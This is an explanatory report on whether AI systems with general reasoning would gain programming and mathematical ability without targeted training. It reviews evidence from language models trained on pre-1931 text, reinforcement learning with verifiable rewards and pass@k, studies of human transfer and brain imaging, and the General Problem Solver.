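# Whether AI systems that acquire general reasoning would gain programming and mathematical ability on their own

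## The claim and how it can be tested

General reasoning is the ability to draw inferences, search, plan and check across many kinds of problem, as distinct from knowledge of any one field. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that a system with enough of it would become good at mathematics and programming without being trained in either. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, points to human beings as evidence, since they can do both although they evolved for neither. If the claim holds, a developer could unintentionally build a system that programs well. Because much of AI research is programming, such a system might also help develop its successor faster.

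"Without training" can mean several things, though, and what counts as evidence depends on which one a writer has in mind.

Taken literally, the claim is that general reasoning yields mathematical and programming ability even when the training data contained no material on either. This report calls that the *no-exposure reading*. For example, a system trained only on novels and letters would be able to write a working sorting program from a bare description of what a computer does. Reasoning alone cannot reveal that Python introduces a function with the letters "def", because that is a convention, so a fair test has to supply the notation. The reading would be false if a system reasoned well about other kinds of unfamiliar problems but still failed at programming once it had the notation.

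Under the *no-targeted-training reading*, the general training data may include programming and mathematical material, but developers don't have to target it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, appears to be an example. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) notes that it could write simple programs even though OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to. Evidence against this reading would be a series of broadly trained models that got steadily better at other reasoning while their programming did not improve until developers worked on it.

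On the *learning reading*, which is weaker still, a general reasoner would acquire both skills quickly once it had something to learn from, such as a manual or a few worked examples. A logician who learns Python in two weeks fits this reading. It would be false if good reasoners needed as much material as poor ones to reach the same level.

The claim applies only to systems that can already reason generally, so a defender can answer any failure by saying that the system was not general enough. That reply is sometimes right, but a test can count against the claim only if researchers measure the system's reasoning separately, on problems that involve neither mathematics nor code.

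### Optimised for the task, or generalising to it

The claim rests on a distinction that the AI researcher Richard Ngo drew in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). In a task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task. In a generalisation-based approach, the system handles new tasks with "little or no task-specific training" by reusing what it learned elsewhere. Ngo likened the task-based approach to electricity, a general technology that engineers still have to adapt to each use. The programs that mastered Go and StarCraft were task-based. His examples of generalisation were GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learned to predict the next word and could then do a range of other language tasks, and people, whose evolution and childhood prepare them for adult jobs almost entirely through practice at other things.

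Ngo called this a spectrum, partly because the line between one task and two is arbitrary. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned by playing against itself and then played human opponents, who use different strategies. One can describe that as a single task or as generalisation from one task to another. Similarly, if a model practises on short Python exercises and then repairs a large Java library, how far it has generalised depends on how narrowly one defines a task.

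Ngo also expected the task-based approach to go a long way wherever data is plentiful, and he thought it might automate most tasks in mathematics, given the right training data. He considered generalisation necessary for work like running a company, where examples are few. Mathematics and programming both offer many examples, with answers that a machine can check. A system that excels at them may well have learned them through the task-based approach, so high scores in mathematics are not proof of general reasoning.

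In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo told Filan that one way to think about generality is as efficient learning, such as picking up a new task from a couple of demonstrations. He said that a system can rely on memorised heuristics in a narrow domain, but when data is scarce it needs a method that gets more out of less. This is close to the learning reading.

### How mathematics and code get into a language model

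Most of the systems at issue today are language models, neural networks that developers train to continue text. The first and largest stage of training is *pretraining*. The network processes an enormous body of documents and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the token that came next more probable. Developers don't tell the network which subject a document covers. But the documents include textbooks, homework forums and software, and predicting the next line of a program well takes some grasp of what the program does. According to Chen and colleagues, 8% of The Pile, a public text collection used to train several early open models, is code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

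Pretraining produces a *base model*, and all training after that is *post-training*. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model imitates worked examples, typically questions paired with good answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which the model produces its own answers. The model writes a *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning text, and then an answer. A checking program returns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the outputs that scored 1 more likely. For mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with a known one. For programs, it runs unit tests, which are small checks that the code produces the correct output for given inputs. Developers can run this training at great scale because no human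 has to grade the answers.

Some developers add a stage in between, called mid-training, in which the model continues to predict text, but from a narrower selection that resembles the later tasks (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*).

Answers are easiest to check automatically in mathematics and programming, so developers have built the current "reasoning models" largely by training them on those two subjects. If such a model also reasons well about other things, its general ability may have come from the mathematics and code, which is the reverse of what the claim supposes.

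Testing the no-exposure reading is already difficult at the pretraining stage. Zhang and colleagues call the corpora opaque because outsiders do not know their composition and so cannot tell which skills a base model had before anyone began to improve it. A test would require filtering code and mathematics out of a corpus, then pretraining a model from scratch on what was left. The filtering would be a large job. Code is fairly easy to recognise, but quantities and small calculations turn up in recipes, court judgments and football reports.

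### Models trained on old text

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, partly avoided this problem. They trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a twin on modern web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. Python did not exist before 1931, so talkie's training text gave it almost no exposure to programming. It was exposed to mathematics, however, because the text includes scientific journals, and it performs about as well as its twin on numeracy tests.

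For the programming test, Levine and colleagues used pairs of old-text and web-trained models at different scales. Each model got a few Python functions in its prompt as examples and then 100 attempts at every problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The old-text models did far worse than the web-trained ones, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct solutions were either one-liners, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt. In the most interesting one, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a system that copied the example with minor edits could also make that change by chance in 100 attempts.

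This counts somewhat against the no-exposure reading, but probably not a lot. Talkie is a weak reasoner by current standards (its makers describe a GPT-3-level model as their next step), so it is reasonable to reply that it was not general enough. The comparison with the twin is also imperfect, because old print has to be transcribed by text-recognition software. Models trained on such transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance that the same amount of computation gave with human transcriptions. There is also an error in the other direction, because the filter let some later text through, and talkie can give details about the Second World War and the United Nations that no document from 1930 could contain. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an earlier cutoff. They had to guard against leaks in post-training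 as well, and restricted the answers in their fine-tuning data to vocabulary from the historical sources.

The same model has also been used to test the learning reading. A developer fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 recorded sessions of software repair, then gave it 446 real repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It solved 4.48% of them on average, between 16 and 23 tasks in each of five runs, according to the model's description page on Hugging Face, *talkie-1930-coder*. So a model pretrained on pre-computer text can learn to fix some real bugs. It is unclear whether it learned *quickly* or whether general reasoning helped. Judging that would require training a network with no pretraining on the same 100,000 sessions and comparing the results.

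Obscure programming languages allow a milder experiment. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested models on Gleam and MoonBit, two languages that barely appear in training data. Fine-tuning on examples worked better than putting examples in the prompt, and further pretraining on raw code and documentation worked better still. On a MoonBit version of HumanEval, an 8-billion-parameter model with the extra pretraining scored 36.82, against 34.81 for a fine-tuned model four times its size. The pretraining used 13.7 million tokens of MoonBit and the fine-tuning half a million, both tiny amounts by the standards of the field. Because the amounts differed so much, the comparison between the two methods was partly a comparison between amounts of data. The results are encouraging for the learning reading, but the models had already been trained on many other programming languages, which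 made their task much easier than that of a general reasoner learning its first.

Zhang and colleagues controlled exposure differently, by generating all the data themselves. Each problem is a small network of quantities linked by arithmetic, which a template turns into a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained models on problems of 2 to 20 operations in one story setting, and added a varying share of the simplest two-operation problems from a second setting. They then trained every model with reinforcement learning on equal parts of both settings. Reinforcement learning failed in the second setting when that setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, it worked even on the hardest problems, which had 20 operations.

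Little carried over without a seed, even though the arithmetic was the same in both settings. Reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers, so it has nothing to strengthen if a model never produces one. But these models had 100 million parameters and were trained only on a handful of story templates. A large model that has met thousands of settings might handle a new one easily, and the 1% threshold is not necessarily universal.

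### Transfer as a difference

If nobody can start from a model with no exposure, one can still ask what a given piece of training adds. *Transfer* is a change in ability at one kind of task caused by training on another kind. As a measurement it is a subtraction:

transfer from A to B = (score on B after training on A) − (score on B without that training)

Suppose a model scores 30% on a programming test, practises logic puzzles, and then scores 36%. The transfer from puzzles to programming is the 6-point gain. The 36% alone would be almost no evidence of the puzzles' effect, since most of that ability came from pretraining. Transfer can also be negative, when practising one skill makes the model worse at another.

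The difference between the two scores is meaningful only if both come from the same starting model under the same test conditions. Even then, the score can rise for reasons other than better programming. Practice on puzzles can teach a model to put its answer where the grader looks for it, or to write a longer chain of thought, and either would raise the programming score without meaningfully improving the model's programming ability. A good experiment therefore includes a comparison model given the same amount of some other training. A small gain can also be due to chance. HumanEval has 164 problems, and for a model that solves half of them the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so a gain of 2 points on one run is little evidence of improvement.

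Researchers measure transfer within programming too. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) examines public models that other teams had tuned to repair software, but these models differ from one another in many ways. To isolate the effect of the task, the researchers also fine-tuned each of two coding models separately on writing, completing and repairing code, then tested the resulting models across the tasks. Since even transfer between repairing code and writing it needs testing, we should assume little about transfer from puzzles.

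### One attempt or many

A score also depends on how many tries the model gets. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Drawing exactly k answers and looking gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain only failures. With n = 10 answers, c = 2 of them correct, and k = 5, there are C(8, 5) = 56 groups made up entirely of failures out of C(10, 5) = 252 groups in total. So pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The tempting shortcut of taking the success rate of 0.2 and computing 1 − 0.8⁵ gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. The score for a whole test is the average over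 its problems.

Large values of k help distinguish between a model becoming more reliable at problems it could already solve and becoming able to solve new ones, which pass@1 does not separate. If a base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 0.02, but its pass@128 is already about 0.92. If training lifts the success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises sharply while pass@128 barely changes. The model could find the solution before and now finds it reliably. For a problem that the base model never solves, pass@128 starts at zero, and a rise suggests that the problem has become solvable.

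Yue and colleagues applied this to RLVR. The trained models scored higher than their base models at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at large k in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9% at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training sharpened abilities the models already had from pretraining. They left open whether much longer training would eventually get past the base model.

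Zhang and colleagues reproduced that pattern on problems of 2 to 10 operations, the range their models had seen in pretraining. On these problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but did not change pass@128. When they trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the base model could do reliably, pass@128 rose, even on problems of 15 to 20 operations. The disagreement over whether reinforcement learning adds new ability therefore seems to be largely about which problems researchers train and test on.

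Using a large k has its own weaknesses. In mathematics, a model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that the base model solved in a set of school word problems, and found at least one valid chain for 24 out of 25, which is reassuring for that set. A program is much less likely to pass unit tests by luck. Another weakness is that "never solves" means only "never within k attempts". A success rate of 1 in 10,000 looks like zero at k = 128, so part of what appears new may only have been very rare.

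### Contamination

All these measurements assume that the test problems are new to the model. *Contamination* is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. It is narrower than exposure. A model trained on a million Python programs has been exposed to programming, but a programming test is contaminated only if the model's training data included that test's problems or answers.

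Chen and colleagues trained Codex, their programming model, on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Those problems formed part of an existing benchmark, so the team wrote the HumanEval problems by hand, though they admitted that even this does not guarantee the problems are new. A published test also becomes less reliable over time, because people copy its problems and post solutions. Yue and colleagues drew part of their programming evaluation from problems dated August 2024 to January 2025, which reduces this risk for models whose training data ends earlier.

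Subtracting a model's score before training from its score afterwards does not remove the effect of memorised answers, because they may not inflate both scores equally. If a base model can recall an answer in one attempt out of fifty, training on an unrelated subject may make it recall the answer more often, and the gain then looks exactly like transfer.

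## Human beings, who evolved for neither mathematics nor programming

Algebra and Python are too recent for natural selection to have prepared people for them. Yudkowsky has explained in some detail why he thinks people can learn them anyway, and what he thinks this implies for AI.

### The argument from common subproblems

Yudkowsky starts by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, and the human brain is only about three times as large, yet humans can learn an enormous range of things that chimpanzees can't. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Evolution gave humans no separate instinct for designing dams or working out relativity. He infers that humans have some set of abilities that help with all these tasks.

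If the same changes to the brain made humans better at many fields at once, those fields must have something in common, even when they look unrelated. Yudkowsky thinks they share underlying subproblems. His example is a ship's captain and a smith, whose work would seem completely different to an ancient Greek. Someone who knew about the cerebellum might notice that both have to correct their movements as they go, so a better cerebellum would make a person better at both jobs. Yudkowsky calls this example hugely oversimplified and doesn't claim to know the full list of subproblems.

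He also thinks people underestimate the overlap, because they can see the differences between a ship and an anvil but not the shared mental work. Learning about the brain has revealed some of that work, so he argues that learning more should reveal more of it. If we can predict which way our opinion will move, he reasons, we should move it now. This is reasonable only if the discoveries mostly show more overlap. Neuroscientists have also found fairly specialised regions, such as one that responds mainly to faces, which are evidence of less overlap.

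By the same reasoning, an AI that is good at the shared subproblems should be close to competence in every field that depends on them. Yudkowsky gives an example at each extreme. An AI that can drive blue cars can almost certainly drive red ones, and its developers would have to add something special to prevent it. At the other extreme, tic-tac-toe doesn't require general intelligence, and specialised programs turned out to be enough even for Go. Most of the disagreement is about pairs of skills between these extremes, such as everyday reasoning and programming.

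He says that people who give general intelligence a central role tend to expect that an AI with one strong ability could acquire another "relatively quickly (or immediately)", without specific effort from its programmers. They also tend to expect rapid gains in capability overall. But "quickly" fits the learning reading, while "immediately" is close to the no-exposure reading. The comparison with chimpanzees is about what humans can *learn*, so it mainly supports the learning reading.

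One objection is that humans aren't very general. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online essay, points out that people would be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen complicated computer program does. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could do that, and that humans have managed to specialise in hundreds of fields for which evolution never produced a specialist, including programming. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that human intelligence isn't universal but is immensely more general than a chess computer's. I think this reply succeeds, since the argument needs only that humans are much more general than other animals.

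The same essay raises a harder problem, the effort needed to build a general system. In its example, an AI's overall power is the product of its scores for social, spatial and scientific ability. Suppose an AI that scores 10 on everything takes as much effort to build as one that scores 100, 5 and 5. The second is two and a half times as powerful, so developers would build it instead. The numbers are invented, but they show how a general system could be an inefficient way to get a good mathematician even if fields share subproblems.

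### Better than people, or just as bad

Yudkowsky concedes that humans are terrible programmers. He thinks one reason is that we have to represent programs with parts of the brain that evolved for seeing and hearing. An AI that could rewrite its own code might give itself algorithms made for programming, and then write bug-free code easily.

Some people draw the stronger conclusion that an AI that matched us at vision should be far ahead of us at mathematics. Their reasoning is that such an AI would have equalled the result of millions of years of evolution, whereas human mathematics had almost no time to evolve and is a by-product of other abilities. Chess is an encouraging precedent, because few people play it well and computers overtook them long before computers could see or talk competently.

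The argument is weakest in its assumption about how the AI came to match us. If its developers trained it on billions of images, it may have acquired specialised machinery for vision, much as humans did, and that machinery might be no better suited to algebra than ours. Chess programs aren't much use as evidence either, since they were specialised for chess.

*Could a digital intelligence be bad at math?*, another online essay, defends the opposite view. A simple calculator can be built in a weekend, yet children spend years learning arithmetic and remain slow and unreliable at it. The essay suggests that people store sums as a kind of verbal look-up table and handle everything else with systems built for sight and speech. A digital mind that learned other skills first might learn arithmetic in an equally convoluted way, even though its chips add perfectly. A commenter on the essay noted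 that the neural networks of the time had difficulty learning addition.

Others replied that such a mind could use a calculator. That would handle arithmetic, but having a calculator doesn't make a person good at proving theorems. The essay is convincing on the narrower point that running on a computer doesn't by itself give a system mathematical ability.

### Does practice in one field help in another?

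If programming and other kinds of reasoning share subproblems, practice at one might help with the other. Psychologists call this effect transfer and have studied it for more than a century. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901 that the amount of transfer depends on how many elements two situations have in common. Their theory is close to Yudkowsky's idea, but it led them to expect little transfer between dissimilar tasks. Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2018), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, trace to this theory the modern distinction between near transfer (between similar tasks) and far transfer (between dissimilar ones). Reviews of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training have found little evidence of far transfer.

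Programming looked more promising, because it involves breaking problems into parts and testing solutions. Many early studies taught children Logo, a simple programming language. Roy Pea and Midian Kurland, who studied children learning Logo, doubted in 1984 that programming improved general problem solving, but thought it might improve thinking skills close to programming. Later reviewers disagreed about the Logo studies. A 1991 meta-analysis of 65 studies, covering several languages, found an average benefit of 0.41 standard deviations across cognitive tests.

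Scherer and colleagues pooled 105 studies with 9,139 participants, mostly schoolchildren, whose programming courses lasted 25 hours on average. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of the programming group − average score of the control group) / standard deviation of the scores

The last column below converts g into the percentile where the average programming pupil would fall in the control group, assuming scores follow a bell curve. A value of 50 would mean no benefit.

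| Comparison | g | Percentile in control group |
|---|---|---|
| All effects | 0.49 | 69 |
| Near transfer (programming tests) | 0.75 | 77 |
| Far transfer (all other tests) | 0.47 | 68 |
| All effects, control group given no alternative teaching | 0.65 | 74 |
| All effects, control group taught something else | 0.16 | 56 |

The last two rows make the far-transfer figure less impressive. The benefit was about three quarters smaller when the control group also received some teaching. Pupils in a new course get extra attention and may try harder on the tests, which could account for much of the difference. These two rows combine near and far transfer, but nearly nine in ten of the studies measured far transfer alone.

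Course length also made no difference to the size of the effect, although courses ranged from 2 to 120 hours. If programming practice built a general skill, we would expect more practice to build more of it. Published studies reported larger effects than work issued outside journals and academic publishers (0.60 against 0.34), but this gap shrank when Scherer and colleagues removed ten extreme results, which lowered the overall effect to 0.41. Some far transfer probably exists, but it is likely to be small.

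These studies test whether learning to program improves other skills, whereas the claim at issue is that general reasoning would lead to programming ability. Yudkowsky could also reply that people use the same brain machinery to learn every field, and that 25 hours of Logo would hardly change it. This is a fair reply, but it implies that a person who has learned one field still has to learn the largely new content of the next. The distinction between machinery and content is less clear for a language model, because the same training produces both.

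### What the brain uses for code and mathematics

Brain imaging is a more direct way to look for shared machinery. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues, 2020) compared two candidates, the multiple demand system and the language system. The multiple demand system is a set of regions that become active in many kinds of difficult task, including logic and memory tasks. The language system responds to speech and text.

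Adults in a brain scanner read either a short program or the same problem written in English, then predicted the result. Both versions require the same calculation, so comparing them separates reading code from doing the calculation it describes. Twenty-four people read Python and 19 read ScratchJr, a picture-based language for young children. To locate the two systems in each person's brain, the researchers also had participants remember the positions of squares on a grid and read sentences and strings of made-up words.

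The multiple demand system responded more strongly to code than to the matching English problems, in both programming languages. The language system responded more strongly to the English problems, and no more strongly to ScratchJr than to made-up words. Ivanova and colleagues found no part of the multiple demand system that specialised in code. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* reports a similar result from 15 experienced programmers, whose brain activity while reading code overlapped with their activity during formal logic and, to a lesser degree, mathematics.

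This is what we would expect if programming draws on general abilities, but the evidence is weaker than it may appear. Two tasks can activate the same region without requiring the same computation, and the participants only read short snippets, which is much easier than writing a large program. They had also been programming for years (6.3 on average in the Python group). Ivanova and colleagues infer that the multiple demand system must store knowledge of code as well as process code, and the participants had to acquire that knowledge.

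In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics of equal standing. Participants heard statements and had four seconds to decide whether each was true, false or meaningless. Some statements were mathematical, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant," and others were about history and nature.

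In the mathematicians, advanced mathematics activated regions that also responded to simple sums and to the sight of numbers, with almost no overlap with language regions. Some of these regions belong to the multiple demand system, so Amalric and Dehaene checked whether the mathematics had just been harder. Difficulty apparently didn't explain the activation, because even easy mathematical statements activated the regions more than difficult statements about other subjects.

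Earlier studies had found part of this number circuit in infants and untrained monkeys. So although humans didn't evolve to do topology, they may have evolved a sense of number and space that topology builds on. That weakens the premise of Yudkowsky's argument as it applies to mathematics, and to a lesser extent programming. The direction of cause is also uncertain. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari said that becoming an expert might change how a person does arithmetic, and suggested teaching advanced mathematics to non-mathematicians to find out.

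In the behavioural results, both groups got about 64% of the non-mathematical statements right. On the mathematical statements, the mathematicians scored 63% and the non-mathematicians 37%, where guessing would give 33%. The non-mathematicians were capable and highly educated, but they could not tell the true mathematical statements from the false ones. This shows that general ability helps little in four seconds without the definitions. It isn't a fair test of the no-exposure reading, because nobody had explained to them what a compact group is.

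### Who learns to program quickly

If the learning reading is right, people who reason well should need less instruction than people who reason poorly. *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2020) tested something close to this. The study analysed results from 36 adults with no programming experience who took ten 45-minute Python lessons on a teaching website. Beforehand, they took tests of language aptitude, numeracy, memory and fluid reasoning (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). The fluid reasoning test used visual pattern puzzles, which involved neither mathematics nor code.

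The fastest learner went through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. Fluid reasoning had a correlation of 0.66 with learning speed and 0.71 with the quality of a rock-paper-scissors program that participants wrote afterwards. Language aptitude also correlated with both, at 0.56 and 0.54.

Prat and colleagues then put the predictors together in one statistical model. Averaged over three measures of learning, fluid reasoning and memory explained 34% of the variation between people, language aptitude 17% and numeracy only 2%. Language aptitude was the strongest predictor of how fast people learned, and fluid reasoning was the strongest predictor of the quality of the program.

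The low figure for numeracy is probably misleading. On its own, numeracy correlated with learning speed almost as well as language aptitude did (0.52). But the model adds predictors one at a time, and each predictor's percentage includes only what the earlier ones left unexplained. With 36 people and up to eight predictors, the exact percentages could easily change in a new sample.

The importance of language aptitude needn't conflict with the scans, in which the language system did little, because learning a skill and using it afterwards can draw on different abilities. Ivanova and colleagues themselves suggest that the language system might help people learn to program even if they don't need it later.

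People who reasoned well on problems unrelated to programming learned to program in Python faster. This is the best support in the human evidence for the view that general reasoners would gain programming ability by learning it. It's still a correlation in a small group, and everyone in it already had years of schooling and a good command of English, from which Python takes many of its words.

### Instruction and culture

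People also have a lot of help. Someone learning Python today has a language designed to be readable, lessons that introduce one idea at a time, and a computer that reports errors immediately. Even so, according to *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses*, as many as half of the students in introductory programming courses drop them. Students leave for many reasons, but programming doesn't come automatically to everyone who can reason.

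The comparison with chimpanzees leaves out much of this help. Humans have teachers and books as well as better brains, and people with roughly modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years without algebra. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* makes the related point that human power took a long time to develop and depended on each generation building on the last.

The evidence from individual people therefore supports the learning reading, and gives almost no support to the idea that a reasoner would have either skill without learning it. It also provides little evidence for or against the no-targeted-training reading, because mathematics lessons and programming courses are targeted training.

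Humans do support the no-exposure reading in one sense. The first people to develop mathematics and programming had no textbook to copy. General reasoning can evidently produce both subjects from nothing, given a species, thousands of years, and practical problems such as counting and measuring. An AI might need less time, but we can't infer how much less from the human case.

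## The General Problem Solver and reasoning without knowledge

People bring years of learning to any problem, which makes it hard to see what their reasoning contributes by itself. In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that made reasoning and knowledge easier to tell apart by keeping its problem-solving method separate from its knowledge of each subject. Their previous program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's work on the foundations of mathematics. They hoped GPS would solve a wide range of problems with a single method and help them learn how people solve problems.

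### Means–ends analysis

The method is *means–ends analysis*. The program compares the current situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If it can't carry out the operation yet, it first tries to solve the smaller problem of making the operation possible, called a subgoal.

GPS works with three types of goal, and each type leads to others:

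- **Transform** one object into another. GPS matches the two. If they are identical, it has finished. If not, it sets a goal of reducing the most important difference.
- **Reduce** a difference. GPS looks it up in a "table of connections", which lists the operators relevant to each kind of difference, and sets a goal of applying one of them.
- **Apply** an operator. GPS checks whether the object has the form that the operator needs. If it does, GPS produces the new object and tries to transform that into the target. If it doesn't, GPS sets a subgoal of giving the object the right form.

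*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) follows the program through a short logic problem. The program must turn "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". Three of the available rules are relevant. The swap rule reverses the two sides of an "and" or an "or". The conditional rule turns "if A, then B" into "not A, or B". De Morgan's rule converts "A or B" to "not (not A and not B)" and back.

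| Current expression | Difference from the target | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P, then Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swap | (if not P, then Q) and R |
| (if not P, then Q) and R | "if–then" where the target has "or" | De Morgan | Doesn't fit, and GPS rejects the subgoal |
| (if not P, then Q) and R | "if–then" where the target has "or" | Conditional | (P or Q) and R |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap | (Q or P) and R, which is the target |

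In the second row, GPS tried De Morgan's rule because it changes one connective into another. But that rule needs an "or" or an "and", so GPS set a subgoal of removing the "if–then", which was the difference it was already trying to reduce. To avoid looping, GPS ranks differences by difficulty and drops any subgoal that is no easier than the goal it came from. The online summary *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a trace in which the program needed 16 goals to find these three rewrites.

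### What people had to supply

Newell called the part of the program that deals with one subject a "task environment". By 1963 this version of GPS had two complete task environments, one for logic and one for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. In the puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. The general core used 4,700 words of memory, the logic environment 2,100 and the puzzle environment 900.

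Going by those sizes, GPS was mostly general, but it relied heavily on the smaller, subject-specific parts. For each subject, a person had to write down the objects, the operators, the kinds of difference and their order of importance, and the table of connections. The table listed the operators useful for each purpose, and that knowledge is a large part of what a student of logic has to learn.

Newell described the work needed to add trigonometric identities to GPS, a task the team had worked out by hand but never run. Someone would have to write a routine for reading the formulas, list the identities and build a new table. Simplifying expressions, such as turning x + x into 2x, needed special code, which had taken about 200 instructions in an earlier version. The core could use the rule a(b + c) = ab + ac, but not the same rule with an indefinite number of terms in the brackets. Someone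 would also have to decide how GPS should do arithmetic, so that 2/2 became 1 while 3/2 stayed as it was. Newell warned that all this still required "an intimate knowledge" of how GPS worked.

In their 1969 book on GPS, George Ernst and Newell reported running it on eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi and simple integrals. GPS did some mathematics, but only after a person had written down the rules of integration and when to use them.

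### Why the search grew

If five operators apply at every step of a problem, there are about 10 million possible sequences of ten steps. Means–ends analysis reduces this number by considering only operators that reduce a difference, which works as long as the differences are a good guide. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle they sometimes aren't, because at one point two people have to row back to the bank they came from. This doesn't matter much because the puzzle has at most 32 arrangements (0 to 3 missionaries and 0 to 3 cannibals on the near bank, with the boat on either side). Logical expressions, by contrast, can grow without limit.

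The limited memory of computers at the time made this worse. According to Newell, a goal took 100 to 150 words of memory and GPS had at most 16,000 words of working space, enough for 107 to 160 goals before it had to move some to slower storage. With five choices at each step, even a million times as much memory would have allowed only eight or nine more steps.

How a person sets up the problem can matter more than the size of the computer. The computer scientist Saul Amarel formulated the missionaries and cannibals puzzle in several ways to see how each affected a mechanical solver's efficiency, and the better formulations left far less to search. GPS couldn't reformulate a problem. Newell noticed the same sensitivity in his trigonometry example, where even the treatment of the minus sign affected the whole program. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen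 Newell* (2024), he spent much of his later career trying to overcome the "limitations and inflexibilities" of GPS and its sister programs.

### Programming as a problem for GPS

Simon tried the same methods on programming in "Experiments with a Heuristic Compiler" (1963). A compiler is a program that translates a programmer's instructions into ones a machine can carry out. Simon wanted to know whether writing a program is a "problem" in the sense used in work on GPS.

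Part of his system started from descriptions of the computer's memory before and after the desired routine had run. Its operators for reducing the difference between them were instructions in IPL-V, the language in which the team had written GPS. If a symbol had to end up in another memory cell, the system looked for an instruction that moved symbols. It then updated the "before" description and compared the two again.

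This worked for short routines, so at least some programming fits means–ends analysis. But Simon had to describe what each instruction does and exactly what result he wanted. That is manageable for moving a symbol from one cell to another, but much harder for a program with loops, where the number of steps depends on the data. RAND's *The Heuristic Compiler*, a longer account of the project, therefore investigated the problem solving involved in programming and the languages and representations a better compiler would need.

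Newell described the project as a first step towards getting GPS to program, through an "independent, GPS-like program". Simon built a new system on the same principle as GPS, rather than giving GPS a description of programming and leaving it to work out the rest. If GPS had been the reasoner the no-exposure reading describes, a task environment for programming would have been enough.

### The knowledge principle

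Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, concluded that researchers had overemphasized the method. In 1965 he and his colleagues at Stanford began DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from a mass spectrum, which records the masses of the fragments the molecule breaks into. At first the program generated every structure that fitted the chemical formula, which gave far too many candidates for molecules of moderate size.

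The team then added rules that chemists used. A ketone, for example, contains a carbon–oxygen group with a mass of 28, and the molecule tends to break on one side of that group or the other. Either fragment can keep the group, so the spectrum should have two peaks whose masses add up to that of the whole molecule plus 28. A few rules like this eliminated most of the candidates. Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat later generalized this lesson as the *knowledge principle*, the idea that a system performs at a high level mainly because of its specific knowledge of its field.

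The failures of GPS are weak evidence for this. GPS had little knowledge, but it also had very little memory and could neither learn nor reformulate a problem, so it is unclear which of these limitations mattered most. DENDRAL is better evidence, because adding knowledge of chemistry to much the same procedure made a hopeless search feasible. But this is still a comparison between more and less knowledge, rather than between good and poor reasoners with the same knowledge.

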